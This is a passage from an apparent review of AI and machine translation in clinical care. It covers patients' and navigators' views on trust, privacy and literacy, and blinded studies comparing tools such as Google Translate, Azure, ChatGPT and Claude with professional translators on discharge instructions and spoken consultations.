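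Human interpreters have trouble with dialects too. Most of the Spanish interpreters the navigators encountered came from Mexico. *Language Concordance and Interpreter Use in Primary Care* describes focus groups with 62 Spanish-preferring patients of two safety-net providers in Southern California, which serve many people with little or no insurance. Patients whose doctors used formal interpreters appreciated the clearer communication but reported dialect differences, inadequate interpretation, and longer, somewhat impersonal visits. So dialect is a reason to distrust an app only if the app handles it worse than the available interpreter would, and these interviews cannot show whether it does. *Promoting HIV, Hepatitis B Virus, and Hepatitis C Virus Screening Among Migrants* reports that 33 migrants interviewed at a medical check-up in France disagreed about the quality of translation to expect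 from interpreters and apps.

The surgical patients preferred a human interpreter for frightening news. They associated people with empathy and an understanding of their culture. One told the researchers, "If I'm scared or it's something delicate, I prefer a person." Jeenie's *At Mass General Brigham, Researchers Tested AI and Remote Video Interpretation* (2026) adds that patients with low acculturation felt this most strongly. Jeenie supplied the human interpreters and profits from such a finding. If the finding is right, the patients who depend most on an interpreter also have the strongest preference for a human one, so a hospital that surveys patients who already speak some English could misjudge their wishes.

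Patients want a person to do more than interpret. At one navigator's clinic, interpreters must translate word for word and may not step in when they notice a misunderstanding. The navigator steps in instead, and reminds silent patients of the questions they had planned to ask. She also described families who sleep beside their babies but tell the doctor they use a crib, because they know doctors expect that answer. Even a flawless translation, by a machine or an interpreter, would pass on the false answer. When the navigator is present, she asks the doctor what parents who share a bed with their baby should keep in mind, and the doctor can then give safer advice.

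Caregivers at the children's hospital raised similar concerns about losing human contact. The parent of a nonverbal daughter wanted her to see the provider and point to where it hurt. A Portuguese speaker was afraid that AI would change what they wanted to say and found it easier to explain things to an interpreter. A Mandarin speaker called AI "cold" and humans "warm", but also thought some people might be more comfortable without another person there, if the translation was good enough. These two opinions are compatible because they concern different conversations, but a survey that asked this caregiver to choose between AI and interpreters would have recorded only one of them.

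### Privacy and fear of disclosure

With a translation app, no interpreter hears the conversation, but the app may send it to a company's servers. The app may therefore appeal to people who want to hide an illness from a neighbor and deter those who fear the government.

Many of the navigators' clients are undocumented immigrants who worry that their personal details could reach immigration authorities. One navigator worked with families who refuse to get driver's licenses because a license would put them "in the system", even though they know what can happen if the police stop them. Many navigators said that clients who already knew them had recently become more distrustful. The fear also keeps some people away from health care, because getting care usually requires giving personal information.

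The navigators said that clients would describe symptoms and medical history but hesitate to give a phone number, an address or a Social Security number. Most navigators expected that clients would ask an AI tool about a symptom but would be reluctant to log in or let it save the conversation. One disagreed, saying that most of the families he helped could not read well even in Spanish and rarely thought about such issues.

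This creates a difficulty for translation built into a patient portal, which cannot help people who are afraid to log in. All the caregivers Tse and colleagues interviewed already had portal accounts, so the study did not include anyone who had refused to open one. At their hospital, 55% of Spanish-speaking patients had activated an account, compared with 86% of English-speaking patients. Language and lack of equipment probably explain some of that difference.

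Huang and colleagues suggest using small language models that run on the patient's own phone, so that the text never leaves it. They acknowledge that a phone can be lost, that someone could force its owner to unlock it, and that small models are less capable. If a smaller model also translated less accurately, patients would gain privacy but get more errors.

### Literacy, phones and internet access

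Many translation tools are designed for people who can read. Some of the navigators' clients could read neither English nor Spanish. For Guatemalan families with low literacy, one navigator made a flyer with pictures and a QR code that played the information aloud in Q'anjob'al, a Mayan language, but many of the families didn't know how to use a QR code. Other clients had flip phones or outdated smartphones, and some who lived in trailer parks had to go outside to get a signal.

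A Pashto-speaking caregiver at the children's hospital suggested speech translation for people who cannot read or write their own language. It may help some of them, but it failed for two illiterate patients in Geneva, one a Romanian speaker and the other a Turkish speaker. Both were reluctant to try the app, became visibly upset, and had trouble remembering to tap the microphone and speak in short turns. Staff called an interpreter for each of them. A researcher watched only 15 consultations, including these two.

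Speech apps also display text, which gives users a partial check. In Geneva, speakers usually looked at the phone after talking to see whether the app had recognized their words. People who cannot read cannot make this check, so those who most need speech translation are less able to use it safely than people who could have typed.

### Control over the kind of help

Mass General Brigham's *Lost in Translation* reports that control and flexibility mattered most to the surgical patients interviewed. *Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools* (Paone, 2026) notes that the researchers asked patients what they thought of each kind of interpreter at a particular stage of their care, rather than asking for a single favorite. Patients doubted the AI interpreter's grasp of dialect and emotion, and had concerns about the video interpreter's delays and accuracy.

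Giving patients a choice lets them act on things the hospital doesn't know, such as whether the interpreter on the screen might belong to their church, or whether a subject is too shameful for them to discuss in front of a third person. But patients know much less about which tool will translate the next sentence correctly. As Jeenie points out, the surgical study measured patients' trust, not the accuracy of the translations.

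Like the hospital staff in Leiden, patients seem to decide whether a conversation needs a human interpreter more by how emotional it is than by its medical risk. A hospital that followed only their preferences would sometimes use machine translation for a brief, unemotional question about how many tablets to take, where an error could injure the patient. To avoid this, the hospital could let patients request an interpreter at any time and require one for subjects such as doses and allergies.

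Patients' choices also depend on what is available. Navigators said that Guatemalan patients who speak a Mayan language often ask for a Spanish interpreter because one is easier to get, even though misunderstandings follow. A clinic would record that request as a preference. Deference to doctors can have a similar effect. Several navigators described patients who nod along with the doctor and leave without understanding, and such patients may accept a translation app because the doctor offers it.

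Caregivers and clinicians at the children's hospital worried that AI would lead to fewer human interpreters. If a hospital added an AI interpreter as an option and then cut its interpreting budget, patients would lose the control that had made the technology acceptable to them.

### How patients' reasons differ from clinicians'

Clinicians and caregivers at the children's hospital both knew Google Translate best, worried about accuracy and privacy, and wanted to keep human interpreters. Clinicians were more familiar with newer tools such as ChatGPT. They also spoke more about formal validation and fitting a tool into the medical record, while caregivers talked about filling in a form or managing a night on the ward.

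Both groups wanted evidence of accuracy, but clinicians had more specific ideas about how to get it. One asked for a randomized trial, and another wanted tests on the voices of women and men, young and old. The Mandarin-speaking caregiver wanted someone to compare Google Translate's output with a reliable version, explaining, "I cannot tell whether it's accurate or not." An Uzbek speaker dealt with the same uncertainty by checking translations two or three times, which can catch nonsense but not a mistranslation that reads fluently.

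Fear of blame weighed on the US clinicians in earlier interviews, but it is not among the main themes that the researchers identified in caregivers' and navigators' accounts. The migrants in the Netherlands saw communication as a responsibility they shared with the country's institutions. Patients may therefore be more willing than clinicians to try an app, since they risk their health but have no professional license to lose. However, some patients face a danger from immigration enforcement that their clinicians do not. A nurse practitioner at the children's hospital understood privacy as encrypted transmission. Encryption protects a conversation from eavesdroppers, but it would not reassure someone who fears what the recipient will do with their address.

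Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond translation* that even imperfect AI interpretation often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance. In Geneva, 37 of 42 patients were willing to use the app again, while clinicians were willing to do so after 37 of 52 consultations. Patients may be more tolerant because they have often had to manage with no help, or because they notice fewer errors. Either way, a doctor who takes a patient's relief as a sign that the translation was right may skip teach-back.

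### Whose views are missing

The surgical, portal and children's hospital studies interviewed 63 patients and caregivers in total, 48 of whom spoke Spanish. Samples this small can reveal reasons that researchers had not thought of, but not how common each reason is. Each study took place within a single health system. The portal and children's hospital interviews date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly concern Google Translate, so they provide little evidence of how families regard the language models that have appeared since.

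The children's hospital study used telephone interpreters to include speakers of languages other than Spanish, and the researchers analyzed only the English side of those conversations. Caregivers with complaints about interpreters therefore often had to voice them through one. Some may have softened their complaints, and the interpreters may have softened them further. People who would rather tell a machine than an interpreter about an intimate problem also had to say so in front of an interpreter.

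Huang and colleagues spoke to navigators before patients because they did not want to take information from a vulnerable community while offering little in return, and because they thought patients might hesitate to disclose sensitive facts to an outsider. Navigators see many patients and can describe patterns that no single patient would notice. But they may overestimate clients' willingness to use AI or be unaware of concerns that clients also hide from them. All 14 navigators had extensive experience with tools such as ChatGPT or Google Translate, which many of their clients lacked. They may also have had an interest in describing their work as irreplaceable.

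Several of the preferences concern imagined situations. The surgical patients watched actors' conversations or similar simulations, the navigators responded to cartoons, and the Dutch interviews began with Maria's letter. A person may say they would want an interpreter for bad news but choose the app at two in the morning when the interpreter is forty minutes away. The portal and children's hospital studies are stronger here because caregivers described what they had actually done.

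Speakers of the languages that translation software handles worst are almost absent from these interviews. The children's hospital researchers interviewed one speaker each of Swahili and Kinyarwanda but none of Somali, and the navigator study included no direct interviews with Q'anjob'al speakers. If speakers of Mayan languages tell clinics that they prefer Spanish, researchers who recruit from hospital records will not know to look for them.

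## Blinded comparisons of written translations

Bilingual readers can check whether a translation is accurate, which most clinicians and patients cannot do. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate after its 2017 overhaul, using all 647 sentences from 100 sets of instructions that clinicians had typed for emergency patients. Bilingual translators put the output back into English, and two clinicians judged each sentence. The tool translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. An older study of patient leaflets had found it 60% accurate in Spanish. Errors that could cause significant harm affected 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese.

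One doctor had told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", which in clinical English means to stop taking it. The instruction became to keep the medicine in Spanish and to keep taking it in Chinese. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Other errors came from the doctor's typos. "Low back strain", typed as "low back stain", was translated as a patch on the patient's back. An English reader would recognize the typo, but the software translated it literally. Spelling and grammar errors raised the odds of an inaccurate translation 2.6 times in both languages.

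In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested more languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers from outside health care read Google's translations of 20 common instructions and explained them aloud in English. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish and 90% in Tagalog, but in only 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction about pain relief. The Armenian figure is imprecise because it comes from two people judging the same 20 phrases, but Taira and colleagues still called the tool "not ready for prime time use" in emergency departments.

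### How raters score a translation

Most later studies use some version of four scales, each running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The first two are fluency and adequacy. An adequacy score of 3 means that about half of the original information came through, in a rubric described by Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*. The third scale, meaning, measures whether the sense of the original is unchanged. The fourth scale, severity, concerns the likely effect of any error on the patient's care:

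- 5: no effect
- 4: unclear effect
- 3: delays care
- 2: impairs care
- 1: harms the patient

A severity score of 3 or lower therefore marks a clinically significant error.

Researchers often report the average score, which can hide dangerous errors. If 95 passages score 5 for severity, where lower scores are worse, and five score 1, the average is 4.8. The average is also 4.8 if 80 passages score 5 and 20 score 4, but in that case nobody is likely to come to harm. The share of passages that score 3 or lower is more useful to a hospital.

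### Machine and professional translation at Seattle Children's Hospital

Neither of the Google Translate studies included a human translation, so they could not show how many errors professional translations contain. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. The sets ranged from 76 to 1,177 words. Twenty-seven were entirely template text, and six were entirely free text.

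A translation company and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system, each translated all 34 into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital chose Azure over an LLM because its language staff preferred Azure after a trial on two sets of instructions per language, and its informatics leaders feared that an LLM would hallucinate. The team then tried to improve Azure with the hospital's own translated handouts. The vendor didn't offer this option for Somali, and in small blinded trials it helped only in Vietnamese.

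The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words for scoring. Two professional translators per language, who had not worked on the translations, practiced together on six sets and then divided the sections between them. They saw the English beside a translation but were not told whether a person or a machine had produced it. The same translator scored both versions of each set, at different times, so that any harshness in scoring would apply to both versions. If a translator could not tell whether an error mattered clinically, two pediatricians decided.

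The researchers tested whether the machine was noninferior to the professionals, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, which they set at 0.2 points on the 5-point scales. For each scale, they subtracted the machine's average score from the professionals' and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference. They considered the machine noninferior only if the whole interval lay below 0.2.

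In Spanish, machine translation passed on adequacy, where the difference was 0.08 and the interval ended at 0.19, and on severity (0.03, ending at 0.14). It failed on meaning, where the difference was also 0.08 but the interval ended at 0.20. The adequacy and meaning results were almost identical, so their different outcomes probably mean little. Machine translation failed more clearly on Spanish fluency, where it trailed by 0.38 points. In the other three languages it failed on every scale. On severity it trailed by 0.83 points in Vietnamese, 0.91 in Chinese and 2.05 in Somali.

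In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made clinically significant errors in 10 of the 148 sections (7%). In Chinese, the machine made them in 52% of sections and the professionals in 20%. The figures for Vietnamese were 41% and 14%, and for Somali 92% and 13%.

The severity scale does not record how likely a reader is to notice an error, although this partly determines whether the error does any harm. Some errors would puzzle parents, who might then phone the hospital to ask about them. One translation told parents to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. Another told them to check the position of the "test tube" before each feeding instead of the nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach. A third error would be harder to notice. In a plan that divides a child's symptoms into colored zones, the original told a child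 who felt unwell to take rescue and controller medicines. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out the medicines, and nothing on the page would show that an instruction was missing.

Fluency scores roughly indicate which readers would be suspicious of a translation. Machine translation scored 3.82 in Spanish but 2.08 in Somali, so a Somali-speaking parent would often see that the text was bad but not know what it should have said. Translations that are fluent but wrong are a bigger worry in languages that the software handles well.

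### From sections to whole documents

A family takes home a whole document, and one bad section can be enough to injure a child. If each section has a probability p of containing a clinically significant error, and errors occur independently, the probability that a document of n sections contains at least one is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Seattle documents had an average of 148 ÷ 34 = 4.35 sections. For Spanish, p was 10 ÷ 148, or 6.8%, so the formula gives 1 − 0.932^4.35, or 26%. Martos and colleagues found errors in 23.5% of the machine-translated Spanish documents. The table shows the same calculation for the other languages and for the professional translations.

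| Documents with a clinically significant error | Machine, predicted | Machine, found | Professional, predicted | Professional, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese | 96% | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali | 100% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

The predictions are all somewhat high because documents varied in length, and a long one can contain several errors but counts only once. Errors also cluster, for instance when a translator picks the wrong word for a term that recurs throughout a document.

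Clustering of errors within documents matters most in the Spanish result. The professional and machine translations each had 10 bad sections, but the professionals' were in four documents and the machine's were in eight. Twice as many families would therefore have received a faulty sheet from the machine, despite the same error rate per section. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.22). The p-value is consistent with five documents having errors only in the machine's version, one only in the professional's, and three in both. With so few documents, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points in the machine's favor to 25 in the professionals' favor. The study therefore gives good evidence that the machine's Spanish was close to professional quality section by section, but very little evidence about whole documents.

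The same arithmetic applies to the 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, which had about 6.5 sentences per set of instructions. If the harmful errors were independent, a rate of 2.3% per sentence would put at least one in 14% of the Spanish documents, and the Chinese rate of 7.7% would put at least one in 41%. The true shares may be lower because errors can cluster in the same documents. But a hospital that takes "2% of sentences" to mean 2% of documents is probably underestimating how many contain a harmful error.

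### Large language models on discharge instructions

The Seattle results apply to one neural translation system, and LLMs may do better. The most favorable results come from Boston, where Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. They refined a prompt on small batches of real instructions, then used it to translate 100 other randomly chosen instructions into Spanish. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5.0 on every scale.

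Only one translation received a 3, from a reviewer who objected to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion". On a second look, the team accepted it as one of several correct terms and attributed the objection to regional differences in Spanish. That left no translation with a clinically significant error, although finding none in 100 documents is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

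Claude may well be much safer than Azure, but comparing the Boston result with the eight faulty Spanish documents out of 34 in Seattle does not establish this. The Boston raters gave Claude 5.0 for severity, while the Seattle raters gave professional human translators 4.69. Either Claude writes better medical Spanish than professionals do, or the Boston raters were more lenient, or the Boston texts were easier. The Boston study included no human translations, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

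*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, according to Kokorelias and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google about 80%. Potentially harmful errors appeared in no more than 6% of instruction sets. In Seattle, raters found clinically significant errors in 88% of the machine-translated Chinese documents. The software alone can't explain a gap that wide. The Seattle raters also faulted 59% of the professionally translated Chinese documents, so they probably applied a stricter standard.

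LLMs do not always translate better than older tools. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two tools with professional translators on 20 standardized instructions. Both tools performed about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, raters reported clinically significant errors in 33% of ChatGPT's translations, 23% of Google Translate's and 8% of the professionals'.

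Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. They translated four short instructions with the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, and a hospital translator for each language scored the results without knowing which tool had produced them. Averaged over Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, ChatGPT-4 scored 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google 3.50. Only the Albanian difference between ChatGPT-4 (3.75) and Google (3.19) was statistically significant. The translators marked some Albanian and Portuguese passages from Copilot and Google as potentially harmful, but none from ChatGPT-4.

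That clean record covers 12 translations, and the reviewers' comments still identified problems in them. ChatGPT-4 dropped the word "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in Albanian instructions for a pregnant woman with bleeding. It also translated "PCP" (primary care physician) in a way that meant Albanian readers would not know which doctor to call. Google translated the "dates" of the pregnancy as "appointments". All three tools translated medicine names that the reviewers wanted left in English so that patients could find the product at an American pharmacy.

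### Why accuracy differs so much between languages

The amount of text available for training is an obvious cause. Seattle Children's had 1,917 translated handouts in Spanish for its system, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports tests of an LLM, ChatGPT-4o, on hospital discharge instructions in six languages. Armenian and Somali, which have little text available, received lower ratings than Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Spanish. Armenian had also come last in the test of Google Translate that Taira and colleagues began in 2019, so the problem has persisted with newer technology.

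But training text can't fully explain the differences between languages. Chinese and Russian are common on the web, yet translation tools have had trouble with both. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but in a 2019 study summarized by Elliott and colleagues, Google's Hindi translation of child-safety advice scored below 2 out of 5, while its Spanish translation scored 4.95. Grammar also matters. Chinese usually puts an "if" clause before the instruction it applies to, so the software has to rearrange long English sentences.

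One sentence that Khoong and colleagues tested told the patient to see their family doctor tomorrow for refills, and to get emergency care if they became confused or had severe abdominal pain. In the Chinese translation, the confusion and pain became reasons to see the family doctor tomorrow, followed by an instruction to seek treatment immediately. A patient reading it could reasonably wait a day. The sentence was translated accurately into Spanish, which can keep the English order.

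The term "low-resource language" also covers a wide range. In *Labadain-MedQA*, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste that has little digital text. They gave the model ten sample translations and had it revise its own spelling in a second pass. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals then rated 100 short medical questions and answers for accuracy and fluency, without knowing which versions were human. The human translations averaged 4.43 and Gemini's 4.02. That gap is twice the margin the Seattle team would accept, but far smaller than the gaps of 1.7 to 2.1 points in Somali. The prompt may partly explain the smaller gap, and so may the texts, which came from study flashcards and an online encyclopedia and did not include instructions for looking after a sick child.

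*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes a study of Hindi translations of 100 CT scan summaries, in which a better prompt nearly tripled one measure of agreement with reference translations. Clinicians still found omissions that changed the nuance of a diagnosis.

A result for the patient's language may still not fit the patient. Volunteers in the study by Taira and colleagues pointed out the difference between traditional and modern written Chinese, and between the Persian spoken in Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan. When the researchers first printed their Farsi worksheet, the software laid out the text from left to right instead of right to left. This made the sheet illegible, but a clinician who does not read Farsi could have handed it to a patient.

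### Tests of newer models

Most of the systems in these comparisons are at least two years old. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 public leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages, then translated its own work back into English. A program called LaBSE compared the result with the original, without anyone reading the translations. LaBSE converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores two texts by how close their lists are, with 1 meaning identical.

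The four models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. Tagalog and Haitian Creole together scored 0.952, compared with 0.948 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). If these results reflect what patients would read, newer models may have closed the gap that Brewster and colleagues found in Haitian Creole.

The researchers warn that such scores may miss an invented dose or a "take" that has become "do not take", which are the errors that matter most. Literal translations may also score higher without being better, because a word-for-word version returns to English more neatly than a natural one. When the models put professional translations back into English, the results scored 0.92 to 0.94, below Claude's 0.987 for its own translations. When the researchers compared the models' output directly with professional translations, the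 languages with little text did score significantly lower, at 0.837 against 0.879 on a different automatic measure. They suggest that the models merely phrased things differently from the professionals, but the translations could also have been worse, and only a bilingual reader could tell.

The models may have seen these leaflets and their official translations during training. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the sentences and found no significant change in scores for 83% of model-language combinations, though Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that had memorized individual sentences would do just as well after the shuffle.

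*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent systems. On February 28, 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini and DeepSeek translate five breast imaging reports into Arabic that patients could understand. Fifty radiologists, nearly all native Arabic speakers, rated the translations without knowing which model had written them. Gemini averaged 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and ChatGPT 3.03. None of the 15 translations confused the left breast with the right.

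The scores are modest for recent models, but the study included no human translation to show how these radiologists would have scored a professional's work. The radiologists' typical scores differed from one another by much more than the 0.2 points that separated Gemini from DeepSeek, while the report being rated made almost no difference. The questionnaire asked about eight qualities, including grammar, terminology and safe wording, but the answers were so closely correlated that they amounted to one general impression. A high safety score may therefore mean only that the radiologist liked the Arabic translation overall.

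Companies have released stronger models since February, but no blinded comparison with professional translators has included them yet. The best evidence on discharge instructions therefore comes from software that a hospital choosing a tool today would probably not buy. The newer models are likely to make fewer errors, but it is unknown how many fewer, or whether Somali translations have improved as much as Spanish ones.

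### Errors in professional translations

Professional translators made clinically significant errors in 12% of the Spanish documents in Seattle, 32% of the Somali, 38% of the Vietnamese and 59% of the Chinese. These rates are surprisingly high, given that US regulations treat professional translation as the safeguard. Strict marking may have raised some of them, since translators paid to look for faults in a colleague's work tend to find some. But other studies have also found serious errors by professionals. In a 2016 comparison of six sentences about diabetes, described by Elliott and colleagues, a professional's Spanish version of one sentence conveyed only about half the information, and raters thought it could delay care.

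Section by section, the Seattle system's Spanish translations were about as safe as those by human translators. Its Somali translations were far worse, with seven times as many faulty sections as the human ones. People who distrust machine translation often assume that human translators make no mistakes.

The "professional" translations in these comparisons may also be partly machine-generated. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small Australian study, used an accredited translation service to produce reference texts in Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. The service said it had drafted the Arabic version with AI tools and had a translator review it, which is now common in the industry. Seattle Children's also used an outside company. If that company worked the same way, its study partly compared raw machine output with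 corrected machine output.

Machine translations seem to be good once a professional has corrected them. In the six-language test of ChatGPT-4o, professional linguists edited one set of the model's translations. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* reports that the edited versions were rated as highly as fully professional translations in every language, and often higher. This was true even for Somali and Armenian, the languages with the worst unedited drafts. The result supports the federal requirement for human review, at least where a hospital can find a reviewer.

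### Whether patients would understand the text

Patients are largely missing from this research. Of the 19 studies of patient information that Elliott and colleagues collected, one involved members of the public and none involved patients. The ChatGPT-4o study is a partial exception because its raters included family caregivers. Elsewhere the raters were translators, interpreters and clinicians, who know what a discharge instruction should say and can often work out what a clumsy sentence means. Someone with little schooling who has just left an emergency room may not be able to do that. They may also not understand an excellent translation if the original English was full of jargon.

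Taira and colleagues came closest to testing understanding, because their volunteers had to explain each instruction in their own words. Their results for Spanish and Chinese were almost identical to those Khoong and colleagues obtained with professional translators, so professional translators may be a fair substitute for ordinary readers in those languages. But the volunteers had lived in the United States for an average of 23 years and all spoke English well, so they could guess the English behind a strange phrase, which a patient with LEP cannot do.

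None of the studies checked whether patients took the wrong dose after reading a translated sheet. A severity score is a rater's prediction of harm based only on the document. The score doesn't account for what the nurse told the patient, whether the patient has a bilingual relative, or whether the patient would call the hospital when confused. Some errors rated harmful would do no harm, and patients might act on a few that raters thought trivial.

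The studies also do not compare translations with the usual alternative, a sheet in English. In the UCSF Action Research Center interview *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong cited a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received written discharge instructions in that language. She would consider machine translation from English into Spanish for low-risk text.

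The Seattle figures support her view on Spanish. About three in four machine-translated Spanish documents had no clinically significant error, and a parent who cannot read English would get little from the original. But only one of the 34 machine-translated Somali documents was free of such errors. A Somali-speaking parent would probably be better served by the approach Taira and colleagues recommend for patient-specific instructions: a copy in English, an interpreter to go through it aloud by phone, and teach-back before the call ends.

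## Studies of spoken machine translation in consultations

Unlike a printed sheet, spoken instructions let a clinician see when a patient looks puzzled and try again. But speech adds new sources of error because the software must recognize the words correctly before translating them. *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology* (2026), a test of AirPods and Meta's smart glasses for nose and sinus care, reports recognition errors such as "liberty disease" for "liver disease" and "throat" for "flow". In one case the device missed the word "not", which reversed an instruction.

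### How errors start and spread

If speech recognition misses a "not", the translation is wrong even when the remaining words are translated perfectly, and the synthesizer reads it in the same voice as everything else. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (2025) reports that an app transcribed "little one" as "Italy won", which ruined the French version of a whole paragraph. Other recognition errors are harmless. The same app got the tense of a French verb wrong but still produced the correct English, "this should calm him down". Multiplying the accuracy of each step therefore gives only a rough estimate of how often meaning is lost.

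Transcripts also lose some of the information in speech. In the Geneva consultations that Hudelson and Chappuis studied, Microsoft Translator turned questions marked only by tone of voice, such as "You don't have hypertension?", into statements, so a patient with high blood pressure would have heard the doctor deny it. The app also ran "one, two, three" together as 123. It had trouble with hesitations, Maghrebi Arabic and people who mixed languages, such as a Spanish speaker who used the French *rendez-vous* for "appointment".

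Patients probably cause more of these problems than clinicians do. A clinician who uses an app every week can learn to speak in plain, complete sentences, but a patient may be using it for the first time while in pain and speaking a dialect. In Geneva, clinicians felt they had understood the patient well enough in only 7 of 18 consultations in non-European languages, though they thought the patient had understood them in 10. Although a history consists mostly of the patient's speech, the US clinicians interviewed by Mehandru and colleagues treated history-taking as fairly low-stakes.

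In *The feasibility of using artificial intelligence-powered translation software*, Chow, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested an app with Arabic-speaking women at an antenatal clinic in Sydney. They attributed errors to soft voices, dialect, English words mixed into the Arabic and relatives who interrupted. Some women were unsure when to start speaking, so voices overlapped. The hospital's guest Wi-Fi also delayed translations until the researchers switched to a 5G connection.

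Short turns reduce overlap and limit a mistake to a few words that the speaker can easily repeat. However, a pause in the wrong place can separate an instruction from its condition, and software that translates each turn separately cannot use the next turn to interpret an ambiguous word.

### Google Translate's voice mode and qualified interpreters

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, published in August 2026, compares the two on real clinical speech. The researchers took 14 passages from recordings of outpatient visits in which doctors discussed diagnoses, tests and treatment. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept the doctors' "ums" and false starts. An investigator read each passage into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Interpreters worked from the original recordings of the same passages.

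Professional translators who had not seen the originals then translated both sets of interpretations back into English. Researchers marked the errors, and a clinician decided which were clinically significant without knowing which language had been used or whether a person or the app had produced the passage.

| Passages with a clinically significant error | Google Translate | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
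| Spanish (14) | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese (14) | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic (14) | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic (14) | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili (14) | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese (14) | 8 | 0 |
| All languages (84) | 28 (33%) | 4 (5%) |

The reported test statistic implies that the app failed on all four passages that an interpreter got wrong and on 24 that the interpreters got right. One significant error changed "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient might skip a preventive medicine on days when their head hurts as a result.

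The app was not tested on patients' speech, and it translated passages read aloud by one investigator rather than the speech of a busy doctor talking across a room. Both conditions probably made translation easier. On the other hand, the investigator read up to 140 words at a time, and an experienced user would pause more often. One researcher marked the app's passages and another marked the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could explain part of the gap between the app and the interpreters, although the two researchers had agreed well on a shared sample of 20.

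The interpreters had completed four-week courses and none had national board certification, so the app did worse than the kind of interpreter a community clinic might realistically employ. However, each language had only one interpreter, so the Amharic result may reflect that person more than the language. The Spanish result is also imprecise, because 2 errors in 14 passages are consistent with a true error rate of anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

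### ChatGPT, Google Translate and UD Talk in Taiwan

An LLM might cope better with untidy speech because it can use the surrounding conversation. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 heart and lung consultations recorded at a hospital in Taiwan between December 2024 and November 2025. The recordings contained 2,450 utterances. Doctors and patients both spoke Chinese, so nobody simplified their speech for a machine.

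The researchers typed the transcripts into ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and into Google Translate. Only UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that relies mainly on Google's translation technology, had to recognize speech, and it heard a research assistant reading the transcripts aloud. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 exchanges from 0 to 5, and 14 Japanese residents of Taiwan rated their satisfaction with 25. ChatGPT had a median of 5 on both measures, while the other two tools had a median of 2. (One of the paper's tables gives UD Talk the 5 for satisfaction, apparently because its columns are in the wrong order.)

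The difference across a whole consultation is probably smaller than the ratings suggest. An investigator chose the exchanges after seeing the translations and left out any that all three tools had translated identically. ChatGPT also received a prompt that named the type of clinic and labeled each speaker, which a clinician using a phone would rarely provide.

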